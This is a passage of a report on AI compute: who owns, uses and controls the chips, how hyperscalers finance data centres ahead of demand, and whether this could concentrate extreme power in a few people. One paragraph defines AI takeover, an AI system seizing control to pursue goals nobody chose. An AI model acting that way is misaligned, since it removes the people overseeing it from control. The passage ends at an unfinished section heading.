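# Concentration of AI Compute in a Few Large Firms and the Risk of Concentrated Power

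## What AI compute is and why its ownership might matter

AI compute is the computing capacity of the specialised chips used to train, study and run artificial intelligence models. A few very large companies own most of these chips, which are housed in data centres. Those companies can borrow on the strength of their whole business, so they can build data centres before any customer has agreed to rent the space. Some researchers fear that ownership on this scale could eventually give a very small group of people power that nobody else could check. Judging that fear requires some knowledge of engineering, corporate finance and politics.

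### What the chips do

An AI chip performs very large numbers of multiplications and additions at once. The leading examples in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) are Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper chips, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. (Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware. Many public figures on compute are its estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales.) One chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven, and Nvidia's H100 cost about $34,000 on its release in 2022. Organisations that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, and each needs tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips.

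Training is the best-known use of AI compute. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, chips run text or practice problems through the model and adjust the numbers slightly each time to improve the output. Training a large model takes weeks.

Most of the computing that leads to a new model happens outside the final training run, though. Researchers test ideas on smaller models, generate artificial training data, and train models that the company never releases. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, with about a tenth of it going to the final training runs of models it released. For two much smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were about 23% and 12%. These shares of spending differ somewhat from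 the shares of arithmetic performed, because experiments keep chips less busy than final runs do.

Inference is the running of a finished model for its users. Every answer requires new computation, so the cost of inference grows with each user and task, whereas a developer pays to train a given model once. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic put a larger share into R&D that year, spending $4.1 billion on R&D compute and $2.7 billion on inference, according to figures Epoch AI derived from press reports of its finances. Many chips can do both kinds of work, so a company with a large fleet for customers can in principle move part of it to research.

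### Counting compute

A bare count of chips would mislead, because a new chip may do several times the work of an old one. Analysts therefore convert everything to H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak speed. The recipe in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* is:

H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit speed ÷ the H100's peak 8-bit speed)

Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e. "8-bit" is the precision of the numbers used in those operations, and Epoch AI chose it because developers now widely use that precision. The H100 is the unit of comparison because it was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024.

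The unit measures theoretical speed. Real performance also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with neighbouring chips, and Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, includes these factors when comparing inference hardware. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li calculated that capacity to run AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew only 2.6-fold. Two companies with the same H100e may therefore be able to serve quite different numbers of users.

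The other common unit is the gigawatt (GW), a billion watts of electrical power. Access to electricity often determines where a data centre can be built and how large it can be. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates one gigawatt with Seattle's average electricity use.

Gigawatt figures can refer to the power of the chips, all the computing equipment or the whole site. Epoch AI estimates that a site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, though in another estimate it multiplies chip power by 2.5 to cover servers, networking and cooling. It also estimates that a site needs 20–50% more power than its computing equipment and uses 60–80% of its capacity on average.

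Gigawatts can be roughly converted into H100e. If a chip draws 1,000 watts and the site needs 2 to 2.5 times that much power per chip, a one-gigawatt site can run 400,000 to 500,000 chips. If each chip does the work of 2.3 H100s, the site has about a million H100e. OpenAI's fleet is close to that ratio. It had 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI converts to about 1.7 million H100e, or some 900,000 per gigawatt. Two years earlier the ratio was nearer 500,000 because older chips did less work per watt. This improvement is why OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupled in each of those years while its power only roughly tripled.

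### Who designs, owns, rents and lends

Making an AI chip involves many companies. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei design AI chips, and most designers leave the manufacturing to others. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips, mainly in Taiwan. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make most of the fast memory used in the chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the most complex machines that TSMC needs. Companies can also split the design work. According to Epoch AI, Google designs the overall architecture of its TPU, the chip company Broadcom handles the physical design and places the orders, and TSMC does the manufacturing.

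A data-centre owner then buys and installs the finished chips. The largest owners are the hyperscalers, which in this report means Amazon, Google (owned by Alphabet), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. An owner that rents capacity to others is a cloud provider. Neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, are younger, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips.

Frontier developers have different relationships with these owners. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the hardware they use. Google DeepMind uses its parent company's enormous stock of hardware, but has to share it with Google's cloud customers and other products. Some companies have several roles. Google designs chips, owns data centres, trains its own models and rents capacity to Anthropic, a competitor. SpaceX trains models and has begun renting out part of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google.

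*Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) estimates that a one-gigawatt AI campus costs about $41 billion. Infrastructure funds and private equity firms provide some of the ownership capital, and banks and private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies) supply loans. The company that uses the compute, the company that holds legal title to it and the institution that financed it may therefore be three separate parties, and more than one of them can reasonably be called the data centre's owner.

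### The financial terms

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips, buildings and power equipment. A balance sheet lists what the company owns and what it owes on a given date, and the difference is the shareholders' equity. A company with a strong balance sheet owns and earns so much, compared with its debts, that lenders expect to be repaid even if any single project fails.

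A company can raise money by selling new shares, which is also called raising equity. The buyers get part of the company and its future profits, but the company doesn't promise to return their money. A company can also borrow by selling bonds. It must then pay investors interest and repay the sum on a fixed date, even if the data centre it built with the money stands empty. Under a lease, a company pays rent to use someone else's asset for an agreed term. This avoids the purchase price, but a commitment to pay rent for fifteen years is a lot like debt.

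Depreciation spreads the cost of an asset over the years in which the company expects to use it, so the annual cost of AI chips depends heavily on how long they are expected to last. Van Nieuwerburgh's representative 200-megawatt training campus costs about $8.2 billion, including about $5.5 billion for computing equipment. Epoch AI puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years. The equipment costs its owner about $0.9 billion a year if the expense is spread evenly over six years, or $1.8 billion a year if it is spread over three. A chip can also keep working long after it stops being desirable. Computation per dollar roughly doubles every 2.5 years from one chip generation to the next, so five years after a purchase the same money buys about four times as much computation. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier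 model trained on it.

Companies finance data centres in two basic ways. In balance-sheet finance, a company borrows or sells shares on the strength of its whole business, regardless of what the new data centre earns. In project finance, it borrows against one project's assets and contracted income. A special purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company set up for one transaction, usually holds the project's assets, contracts and debt. Before construction starts, lenders normally look for an offtake contract, a customer's binding promise to rent or buy the capacity. If they doubt that the customer will pay, a financially stronger company may offer a backstop, a promise to cover part of the loss if the customer stops paying.

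### What counts as extreme power concentration

Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to get the outcomes one wants even when others resist. They call a concentration of power extreme when it meets three conditions: AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire the power, the group uses it to severely disempower a majority of people, and the result becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, defines it more loosely as a small number of people making all of the important decisions about the future. 80,000 Hours expects this to be hard to undo, but does not make that part of the definition.

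Here the term means that a very small group makes the important decisions and others cannot check it. This is closer to the looser version, and it includes groups that rule kindly and groups whose rule might not last.

Ordinary market concentration is much milder. When a few sellers hold most of a market, they can raise prices, squeeze rivals and lobby effectively, but regulators can still fine them or break them up, and voters can change the law. 80,000 Hours points out that no company today earns as much as 1% of world GDP and that over two billion people live in electoral democracies. On the definition above, a company could own every AI chip in the world and still not hold extreme power if courts and governments could make it obey. Even a coup would not by itself give anyone extreme power, since no single government now makes all the important decisions.

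Extreme power concentration also differs from AI takeover, in which an AI system gains control and pursues goals that no person chose for it. In extreme power concentration, people still control the AI systems, but the problem is that very few people do. Making AI reliably obedient would greatly reduce the risk of takeover, but it could make concentration worse, because a would-be ruler has less to fear from an obedient system than from one that might turn against its owner.

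AI adds to the old worry about concentrated power because it might substitute for people. Large undertakings have always needed the cooperation of many people, who can object, leak information or quit. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million to operate. If AI systems could do this work, a group with enough chips to run them would need the consent of far fewer people.

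### The argument in five premises

The argument under examination runs as follows.

1. A few firms own most AI compute.
2. Their balance sheets let them build ahead of demand.
3. This shapes which developers lead.
4. A lead in AI, or control over who gets compute, confers power over others.
5. Existing checks would not contain that power.

These premises are meant to show that concentrated compute could give a small group extreme power. Because the conclusion is about what could happen, the premises need to be plausible rather than certain.

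If premise 1 were false and ownership were widely spread, the argument would fail. One developer might still pull far ahead through better ideas, but that danger would have little to do with who owns the chips and would need different remedies.

Premise 2 is a claim about why these particular firms own most of the compute. In *Nvidia Is Speedrunning the Creation of a Synthetic Hyperscaler*, the newsletter writer taekim says that hyperscalers could pay for capacity before it had customers and rent it out later at higher rates, while the neoclouds' lenders would finance only hardware that already had a customer. taekim also thinks this advantage is eroding. Without the financing advantage, the same firms might still own most of the compute for some other reason, such as designing their own chips. Ownership would be just as concentrated, but newcomers would have a better chance of catching up,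 and reforms aimed at finance would not address the cause.

If premise 3 were false, part of the argument would still hold, because only one half of premise 4 depends on it. Even if extra compute did little to determine which developer has the best model, developers would still need some minimum of it to train models and serve customers. A compute owner who could refuse to rent to them would therefore still have power over them.

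If premise 4 failed, the remaining problem would be expensive cloud services and large profits for the owners, which competition law already exists to address. If only premise 5 failed, the owners would have the means to dominate others, but courts, legislatures, rivals and their own staff would hold them back. The task would then be to keep those checks working as AI improves.

Only premises 1, 4 and 5 have to hold in every version of the argument. Premise 2 mainly explains premise 1, and premise 3 supports only one half of premise 4. Giving each of the five premises a probability of 80% and multiplying them would put the conclusion at about 33%, but that calculation wrongly treats all five as indispensable.

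## Who owns AI compute, who uses it and who controls it

Premise 1 is that a few firms own most AI compute. Ownership matters to the rest of the argument mainly because an owner can usually decide who gets the chips. But an owner may have rented its chips out for years, and the tenant may have no say in what happens to them when the contract ends. This section therefore distinguishes between who owns a chip, who uses it, and who controls it, meaning who can decide who uses it.

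Ownership and use of AI chips can be estimated, but control is harder to measure because it depends on contracts and internal decisions that companies mostly keep private. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks ownership without applying strict legal or financial criteria. It attributes rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and it may attribute a data centre entirely to a technology company that owns it jointly with investors. To measure use, Epoch AI counts the operational chips available to a developer, whether busy or idle.

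### Hard cases

Google rents some of its TPUs to Anthropic. Epoch AI counts these chips as owned by Google and used by Anthropic, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) excludes them from the compute available to Google DeepMind. During the contract, Anthropic can choose whether to use the chips to train a model or serve customers, and Google would have to break or renegotiate the contract to take them back. Google regains control when the contract ends and chooses who uses the chips next.

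Counting every TPU as Google's was reasonable until the end of 2025 but no longer is, because Anthropic is now buying its own. Anthropic ordered $21 billion of TPUs from Broadcom in late 2025 and early 2026. Epoch AI interprets Broadcom's statements as a target of one gigawatt in 2026, or roughly 600,000 chips, which would be 10–20% of that year's TPU production.

Alphabet owns the chips DeepMind uses and decides how much of their capacity it gets. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind's share was about 46% of Alphabet's running fleet at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 32–67%. Alphabet's management can change that share without breaking a contract with an outside customer. In that respect, Anthropic's access to the chips it rents from Google may be more secure than DeepMind's access to its parent's chips.

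Developers don't direct all the computing that runs their models. Customers can buy access to Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the chips that serve these customers, so Epoch AI counts them as Anthropic's. They made up roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025. Before 2026, when Microsoft sold OpenAI's models, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips. Epoch AI leaves those chips out of OpenAI's total, though they may have equaled as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Under either arrangement, the developer may be unable to move the chips to research.

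The owner of a data centre can decide which company uses it, as SpaceX did with Colossus 1 in Memphis. Its lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), used the site until May 2026, when SpaceX agreed to rent all of it and part of its neighbour, Colossus 2, to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as the user. Google, the world's largest owner of AI compute, also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX, starting in October 2026.

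A government can have a kind of control without owning or using any chips. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Beijing had let some H200s in but had not approved large-scale imports. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the stored chips equal about 600,000 H100e, roughly what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025.

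### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates how many chips each designer has sold, mostly from revenue and prices, and then divides them among buyers. It assigns Google's TPUs to Google, Amazon's Trainium chips to Amazon and Huawei's chips to Chinese companies as a group. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because it has many customers and doesn't publish what each one buys. Nvidia discloses that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, and outside analysts have estimated how that half breaks down. Epoch AI combines the disclosure with the analysts' estimates and checks the result against what the buyers say they spend. The analysts' figures implied that Meta accounted for 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If that had still been true in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen in a year when Meta was expanding in AI. Epoch AI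 thought this unlikely and raised its estimate of Meta's share to about 13%.

Revenue shares also need converting into chip shares, because the hyperscalers pay less per chip. If they make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the average price is (1 − h·d) times the full price, while they pay (1 − d) times the full price. The number of chips they get per dollar, relative to the market average, is therefore

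(1 − h·d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at about 50% and d between 5% and 10%, this is 1.03 to 1.06. A hyperscaler that accounts for 20% of Nvidia's revenue would receive about 21% of Nvidia's chips.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google held about 5 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that was in TPUs (90% interval: 3.1 to 4.5 million). Meta held about 2.3 million H100e. CoreWeave, probably the sixth-largest owner, had about 850,000, and SpaceX had about 550,000.

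Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of the leading American hyperscalers. That figure excludes smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled into China through 2025. The median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in the country, and including it would bring China's share to around 10% of the world's stock. In October 2026, Epoch AI used customs records to estimate where chips had ended up since 2022, and similarly put about 10% of compute in China and 72% in the United States. Neither method covers the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, rents compute from Oracle, for instance.

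Epoch AI cannot fully break down who owns about a quarter of Nvidia's compute. Neoclouds, of which there are at least dozens, may own most of it. Other owners include national laboratories and businesses that want their own hardware. Projects supported by foreign governments, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI", brought in about 15% of its data-centre revenue in 2025, but Epoch AI notes that companies rather than states appear to own most of them.

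The 71% was still the latest combined share in Epoch AI's list of findings in November 2026, and the newer evidence is mixed. In the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia's growth came mainly from customers other than the hyperscalers, whose share of its data-centre revenue fell to a little over half. However, shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026 to 2 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That equals a tenth of all the AI compute sold worldwide by the end of 2025, though some of those chips may belong to Anthropic. Compute has become more concentrated by country. The Taiwanese reporter 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, cites Epoch AI's estimate that the United States took 78% of new compute in the first half of 2026. But American hyperscalers also build abroad, so a country's share of compute is a poor guide to any company's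 share.

### Who uses the chips

Epoch AI published its first full estimates of compute use in September 2026. The estimates are for the end of 2025 and cover the five developers thought to have the most compute. The last two columns below are calculated from Epoch's medians and assume a running world total of 16 million H100e.

| Developer | Median use (million H100e) | 90% interval | Share of the five | Share of the world |
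|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 28.4% | 10.9% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 25.8% | 9.9% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 19.4% | 7.4% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 16.3% | 6.2% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 10.0% | 3.8% |

OpenAI's estimate is the best supported, because the company disclosed its power capacity and a separate calculation from its reported cloud spending gives nearly the same answer, 1.64 million H100e. Anthropic's depends on a memo in which OpenAI told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts. That would be roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud compute in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for it by using Amazon's and Google's chips, but OpenAI also had an obvious interest in how the two companies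 compared. For Meta, the main unknown is how many chips went to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. The documentation for the SpaceXAI estimate gives a median of 635,000 rather than 615,000. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that either could have ranked first.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. The world total is uncertain because chips take time to install. About 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, but Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calculates that about 16 million were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' share is 38% of 16 million or 51% of 12 million. But a longer delay would also reduce the estimates for DeepMind and Meta, which Epoch AI derives from the chips their parent companies had bought. Adjusting those two estimates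 for a two-quarter delay lowers the five developers' total to about 5.6 million, or 47% of 12 million. So the five probably used less than half of the world's running compute, though only slightly less if installation is slow.

Epoch AI has not attempted a full breakdown of how the remaining compute is used. Google and Meta use a great deal of compute to recommend content and target advertising, and Google's cloud customers also use some. Smaller developers train language models, and many companies run open-weight models (models that anyone can download). Other uses include image and video generation, biology and robotics.

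### Two ways to measure concentration

Competition authorities often summarise concentration with the Herfindahl index, which adds up the squares of each firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of many tiny firms scores close to zero. The 2023 US merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Taking the five developers as the whole market, and using unrounded shares, gives

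28.4² + 25.8² + 19.4² + 16.3² + 10.0² ≈ 2,220

This score, which covers only the five developers, is that of a market with about 4.5 firms of equal size and is well above the threshold. Counting all 16 million running H100e multiplies each developer's share by 0.383 and each square by 0.147, which reduces the five developers' contribution to about 325. If the other users are all very small, they add almost nothing. If each were as large as OpenAI, as far as the remaining compute allows, the total would be about 970. Either way, the score is less than half the five-firm score.

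A rougher estimate puts the index for ownership between 1,200 and 1,500. Google has 25% of the compute sold and Meta about 11.5%, so Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle share about 34.5%. If those three had equal shares, the five hyperscalers would add about 1,150 points to the index, the lowest possible amount. If one of the three owned as much as Google and another owned all the rest, the five would add about 1,470. CoreWeave, SpaceX and the other small owners add a few dozen points.

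On these figures, premise 1 is true of owners, since five firms hold 71%, but not yet of the leading developers as users. The ownership score is still below the American threshold, but that threshold was designed for assessing mergers and is of little use for judging whether a developer could find another supplier. Meta had no cloud business at the end of 2025, and chips already under a long contract are not available to anyone else. A developer looking for several hundred thousand chips at short notice would therefore have had far fewer options than the index suggests.

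### Could two developers come to use most of it?

OpenAI and Anthropic together used something like 15–20% of the world's running compute at the end of 2025, and their fleets have been growing faster than the total. Epoch AI illustrates where this could lead. Suppose the two have 20% today and quadruple their compute every year, while the world's stock triples. Their share then grows by a third each year:

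share after t years = 20% × (4/3)^t

The share reaches 41% after two and a half years and 84% after five, which Epoch AI rounds to about 80%. It would pass 100% a few months later, so the growth rates must converge before then.

The strain would begin earlier than the formula implies. The two developers would need 30% of all the compute added worldwide in the first year and, assuming that nobody retires old chips, about 95% in the fifth. Everyone else's compute would grow 2.75-fold in the first year but by only 28% in the fifth. Google, Meta and SpaceX would have to almost stop expanding their own labs or rent nearly all their new compute to competitors. Google and Meta would have to do so while their advertising businesses also wanted chips.

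The result is also very sensitive to the growth rates. World compute grew 2.6-fold in the most recent year measured by Li, rather than threefold. At that slower rate, the two developers would reach 80% in a little over three years if they kept quadrupling their compute each year, but about 41% after five years if the slower supply held them to tripling. Epoch AI itself calls the illustration naive. It adds that once the two can no longer grow by taking a larger share of world compute, continued fourfold growth would require the industry's capital spending to more than double every year, which it considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

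There are still reasons to expect some of this shift. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute that year, about three times its 2025 total. Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, forecasts that Anthropic and OpenAI will control most of the world's usable compute by 2028, according to *到2028年，全球大部分AI算力只属于两家公司*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. He expects the industry to add 30 gigawatts in 2026, 50 in 2027 and 70 in 2028, with the two companies taking half of the new capacity by the end of 2027. Because new chips do three to five times as much work per watt, he argues, that half would far outweigh everything already installed. This is a good reason to think that today's stock will soon matter little, but it doesn't show that the two companies will control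 most compute. If they start below half and take exactly half of each addition, their share will approach half but never exceed it, so the forecast needs them to take well over half of what comes online in 2028.

Announced deals are weak evidence of what will actually be running, because contracts can be signed years before the hardware is in operation. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) counts 26 gigawatts of contracted compute for OpenAI, nearly fourteen times its capacity at the end of 2025, and 6 for Anthropic, though some of Anthropic's largest deals are only partly disclosed in gigawatts. The index also tracks Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell chips in publicly known clusters. By July 2026, just under 5% of those chips were in operation and about 80% had only been announced. The index misses many private clusters, so the true figure for chips in operation is surely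 higher.

Even if the two developers came to use 80% of AI compute, they would own only the chips they had bought. Under current arrangements, most of the others would belong to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, SpaceX and the neoclouds.

### Narrower points further up the chain

Some suppliers have a larger share of their market than any owner has of compute. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had sold over 13 million H100e by the end of 2025, about 65% of the world total. Nvidia has reason to want ownership spread out, since a few powerful buyers could bargain down its prices. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia supports neoclouds, including with direct investments, to prevent such buyers from dominating the market.

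Nvidia in turn depends on TSMC, as do most of its competitors. Packaging, the step that joins processor and memory into one unit, also takes place in Taiwan for nearly all advanced AI chips, which is why Epoch AI could trace them through customs records. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* explains that the scarcest input can vary by chip, because two chips may need very different amounts of memory, packaging and advanced circuitry. Huawei's production is limited partly by memory. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it cannot buy memory from abroad.

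## How a large firm builds compute before a customer has signed

The supply of chips limits how much compute the industry can add in a year, and finance largely determines which firms get that compute. Premise 2 is that the largest owners' balance sheets let them build ahead of demand.

Van Nieuwerburgh's representative 200-megawatt campus, which costs about $8.2 billion, gives a sense of how much this matters. If its owner borrowed three-quarters of the cost at 6.58%, the rate in the Meta deal described below, the interest would be about $400 million a year. A start-up with no other business would default if no tenant came. Alphabet's operations brought in about $180 billion in the year to September 2026, or $490 million a day, so less than a day's cash would cover a year's interest on an empty campus. (The idle chips would also lose value, which costs more than the interest.)

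### Profits, bonds, leases and shares

A large firm's cheapest source of money is its existing business. Operating cash flow is the cash a company takes in from customers, minus running costs such as salaries, electricity and taxes. Free cash flow is what remains after capital expenditure. While it is positive, a company can build without raising outside money, as the hyperscalers mostly could until recently. *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) reports that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, found that strong cash flows had reduced the hyperscalers' need to borrow until 2026.

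Alphabet's accounts show this source running short. The third-quarter figures below come from the company's results, which *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) sets out in detail. Some figures for the quarters in between were calculated by subtraction from the company's reported totals.

| Quarter | Operating cash flow ($bn) | Capex ($bn) | Free cash flow ($bn) |
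|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 48.4 | 24.0 | 24.5 |
| Q4 2025 | 52.4 | 27.9 | 24.5 |
| Q1 2026 | 45.8 | 35.7 | 10.2 |
| Q2 2026 | 39.0 | 44.9 | −5.9 |
| Q3 2026 | 42.3 | 51.4 | −9.1 |

In a year, Alphabet's capex rose from half of its operating cash flow to 121% of it. Part of the third-quarter deficit is due to timing. Unpaid customer bills, tax payments, unsold inventory and similar items used up $17.4 billion of cash, and without them free cash flow would have been about $8 billion. But the deficit will probably grow in the fourth quarter. Alphabet has to spend another $63–73 billion to meet its 2026 plan, so if its operations bring in as much cash as they did in the third quarter, it will fall $21–31 billion short.

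The next source of money is bonds, which Alphabet can repay from its search advertising revenue. The hyperscalers issued more than $100 billion of bonds in 2025, according to *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026) from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks. Most of those bonds fall due after more than five years, so they can fund construction that takes several years. Alphabet alone issued $28.7 billion of notes in the third quarter of 2026.

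A company can also get someone else to borrow. BIS describes the usual arrangement, in which a special purpose vehicle buys or builds the data centre using equity from a group of investors and debt from private credit funds, insurers and other institutions. The hyperscaler typically keeps a minority stake and signs a long lease or an offtake contract, and it may add guarantees. Its rent pays the interest, but most of the debt stays off its balance sheet. BIS calls this "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler's obligations work much like debt.

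Finally, a company can sell new shares. In June 2026 Alphabet announced it would raise $80 billion this way, and two days later it increased the amount to $84.75 billion, according to PYMNTS's *Alphabet Increases Record-Breaking Stock Offering to Feed AI Demand* (2026). It was the largest stock offering ever, according to Dina's *Alphabet raises record $85B in equity for AI infrastructure* (2026), and $10 billion of it came from the investment company Berkshire Hathaway. Existing shareholders now own a smaller part of the company. Alphabet also bought back no shares in the third quarter, so they lost a benefit they had received a year earlier.

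Firms don't always use these sources in this order. Meta set up a large joint venture in October 2025, well before Alphabet's share sale, and Alphabet issued both notes and shares in the third quarter of 2026. The notes and shares raised $41 billion, more than four times Alphabet's shortfall that quarter, so the company seems to be raising money before it needs it, while investors are willing to provide it.

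### How Meta's Hyperion deal works

Meta is developing Hyperion, a campus in Louisiana with about 2 gigawatts of capacity, at a cost of around $30 billion. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Meta first owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025. Blue Owl could buy its share for so little because the borrowing left the owners only about $3 billion to provide.

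Debt therefore made up about 90% of Beignet's capital, compared with 25% of Meta's. Lenders would normally consider a company with so much debt risky. But the rating agency Standard & Poor's rated Beignet's debt A+, one notch below Meta's own, because the money to repay it comes from Meta.

Meta is the only tenant. It has agreed to five successive four-year leases, starting in 2029, when the campus should open, and ending in 2049, when Beignet's debt falls due. At each renewal date Meta can give up all or part of the campus. The part it gives up then goes on sale, and if the price is below an agreed minimum, Meta pays the difference:

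Meta's payment = the guaranteed minimum − the sale price, or nothing if the sale price is higher

If the minimum were $20 billion and the campus sold for $12 billion, Meta would owe $8 billion. This promise is called a residual value guarantee. It lets Meta leave after four years while giving lenders much the same protection as a twenty-year lease, provided Meta can still pay.

Under US accounting rules, Meta records neither the future rents nor the guarantee as a liability. Meta says it leaves out the guarantee because payments under it "are not probable" (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *How to Read an AI Headline*). That may well be true, but if Meta never pays on the guarantee, the most likely reason is that it stayed and paid the rent. Van Nieuwerburgh considers it certain that Meta will owe one or the other, though it would owe neither if it left and the campus sold for more than the minimum.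 But Meta would be most likely to leave when demand for data centres was weak, which is also when the campus would sell for least.

This flexibility is expensive. Beignet pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Over the life of the debt, the difference comes to more than $5 billion, which Meta pays through its rent. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that the deal is still worth it to Meta because adding so much debt to its own accounts could hurt its credit rating and, more importantly, its share price. Investors value Meta more like a fast-growing software company than like a company that owns a lot of heavy equipment.

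The deal probably doesn't cover the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's benchmark prices, the buildings and power equipment for a 2-gigawatt campus cost about $26 billion, which is close to Hyperion's $30 billion, and the computing equipment costs another $56 billion. This would fit a pattern he describes, in which hyperscalers mostly use their own money for computing equipment while outside lenders finance the buildings and power supply. If so, joint ventures like this one spread ownership of data-centre buildings far more than ownership of compute. Meta also decides what the campus does for as long as it stays, though it holds only a fifth of the equity.

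### Why a neocloud cannot do the same

A neocloud could copy Beignet's legal structure, but Beignet's lenders were relying on Meta. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, debt often covers 70–80% of the cost of data-centre buildings and power equipment, and a long lease with a financially strong tenant makes such a project attractive to lenders. Before a tenant has signed, a neocloud has no rental income to show lenders and no search engine or social network whose profits could cover the payments.

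Before signing, a developer that needs 50,000 chips by the spring will want to know that the site has electricity and that the chips will arrive on time. A neocloud that has yet to raise the money can guarantee neither. Its lender is waiting for a signed contract, so the neocloud may end up without a customer or a loan.

A hyperscaler avoids this problem by buying the hardware before a customer signs, the advantage taekim described. Mainly companies with large profits from another business have this advantage, and a neocloud would still lack it even with better engineers or a cheaper site.

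The neocloud can still sell shares, find a customer willing to sign early and wait, or rely on a bigger company's credit. Chip makers sometimes guarantee the resale value of the chips that a borrower pledges to its lender, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). If the borrower defaults and the lender has to sell the chips cheaply, the chip maker covers some of the loss. Large cloud companies and makers of graphics chips have also invested more than $100 billion in AI developers and cloud start-ups, according to a speech by Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr summarised in EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026).

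By the end of September 2026, Alphabet had provided $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centres and power equipment, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026). Cape Fear Advisors, a small advisory firm, counted $51.4 billion at the end of June. If the two figures cover the same things, the total nearly doubled in three months. In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at a single campus in Ohio. Support on this scale weakens the claim that only hyperscalers can build early, but it also lets a few large companies decide which newcomers get to build.

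### What the Federal Reserve found

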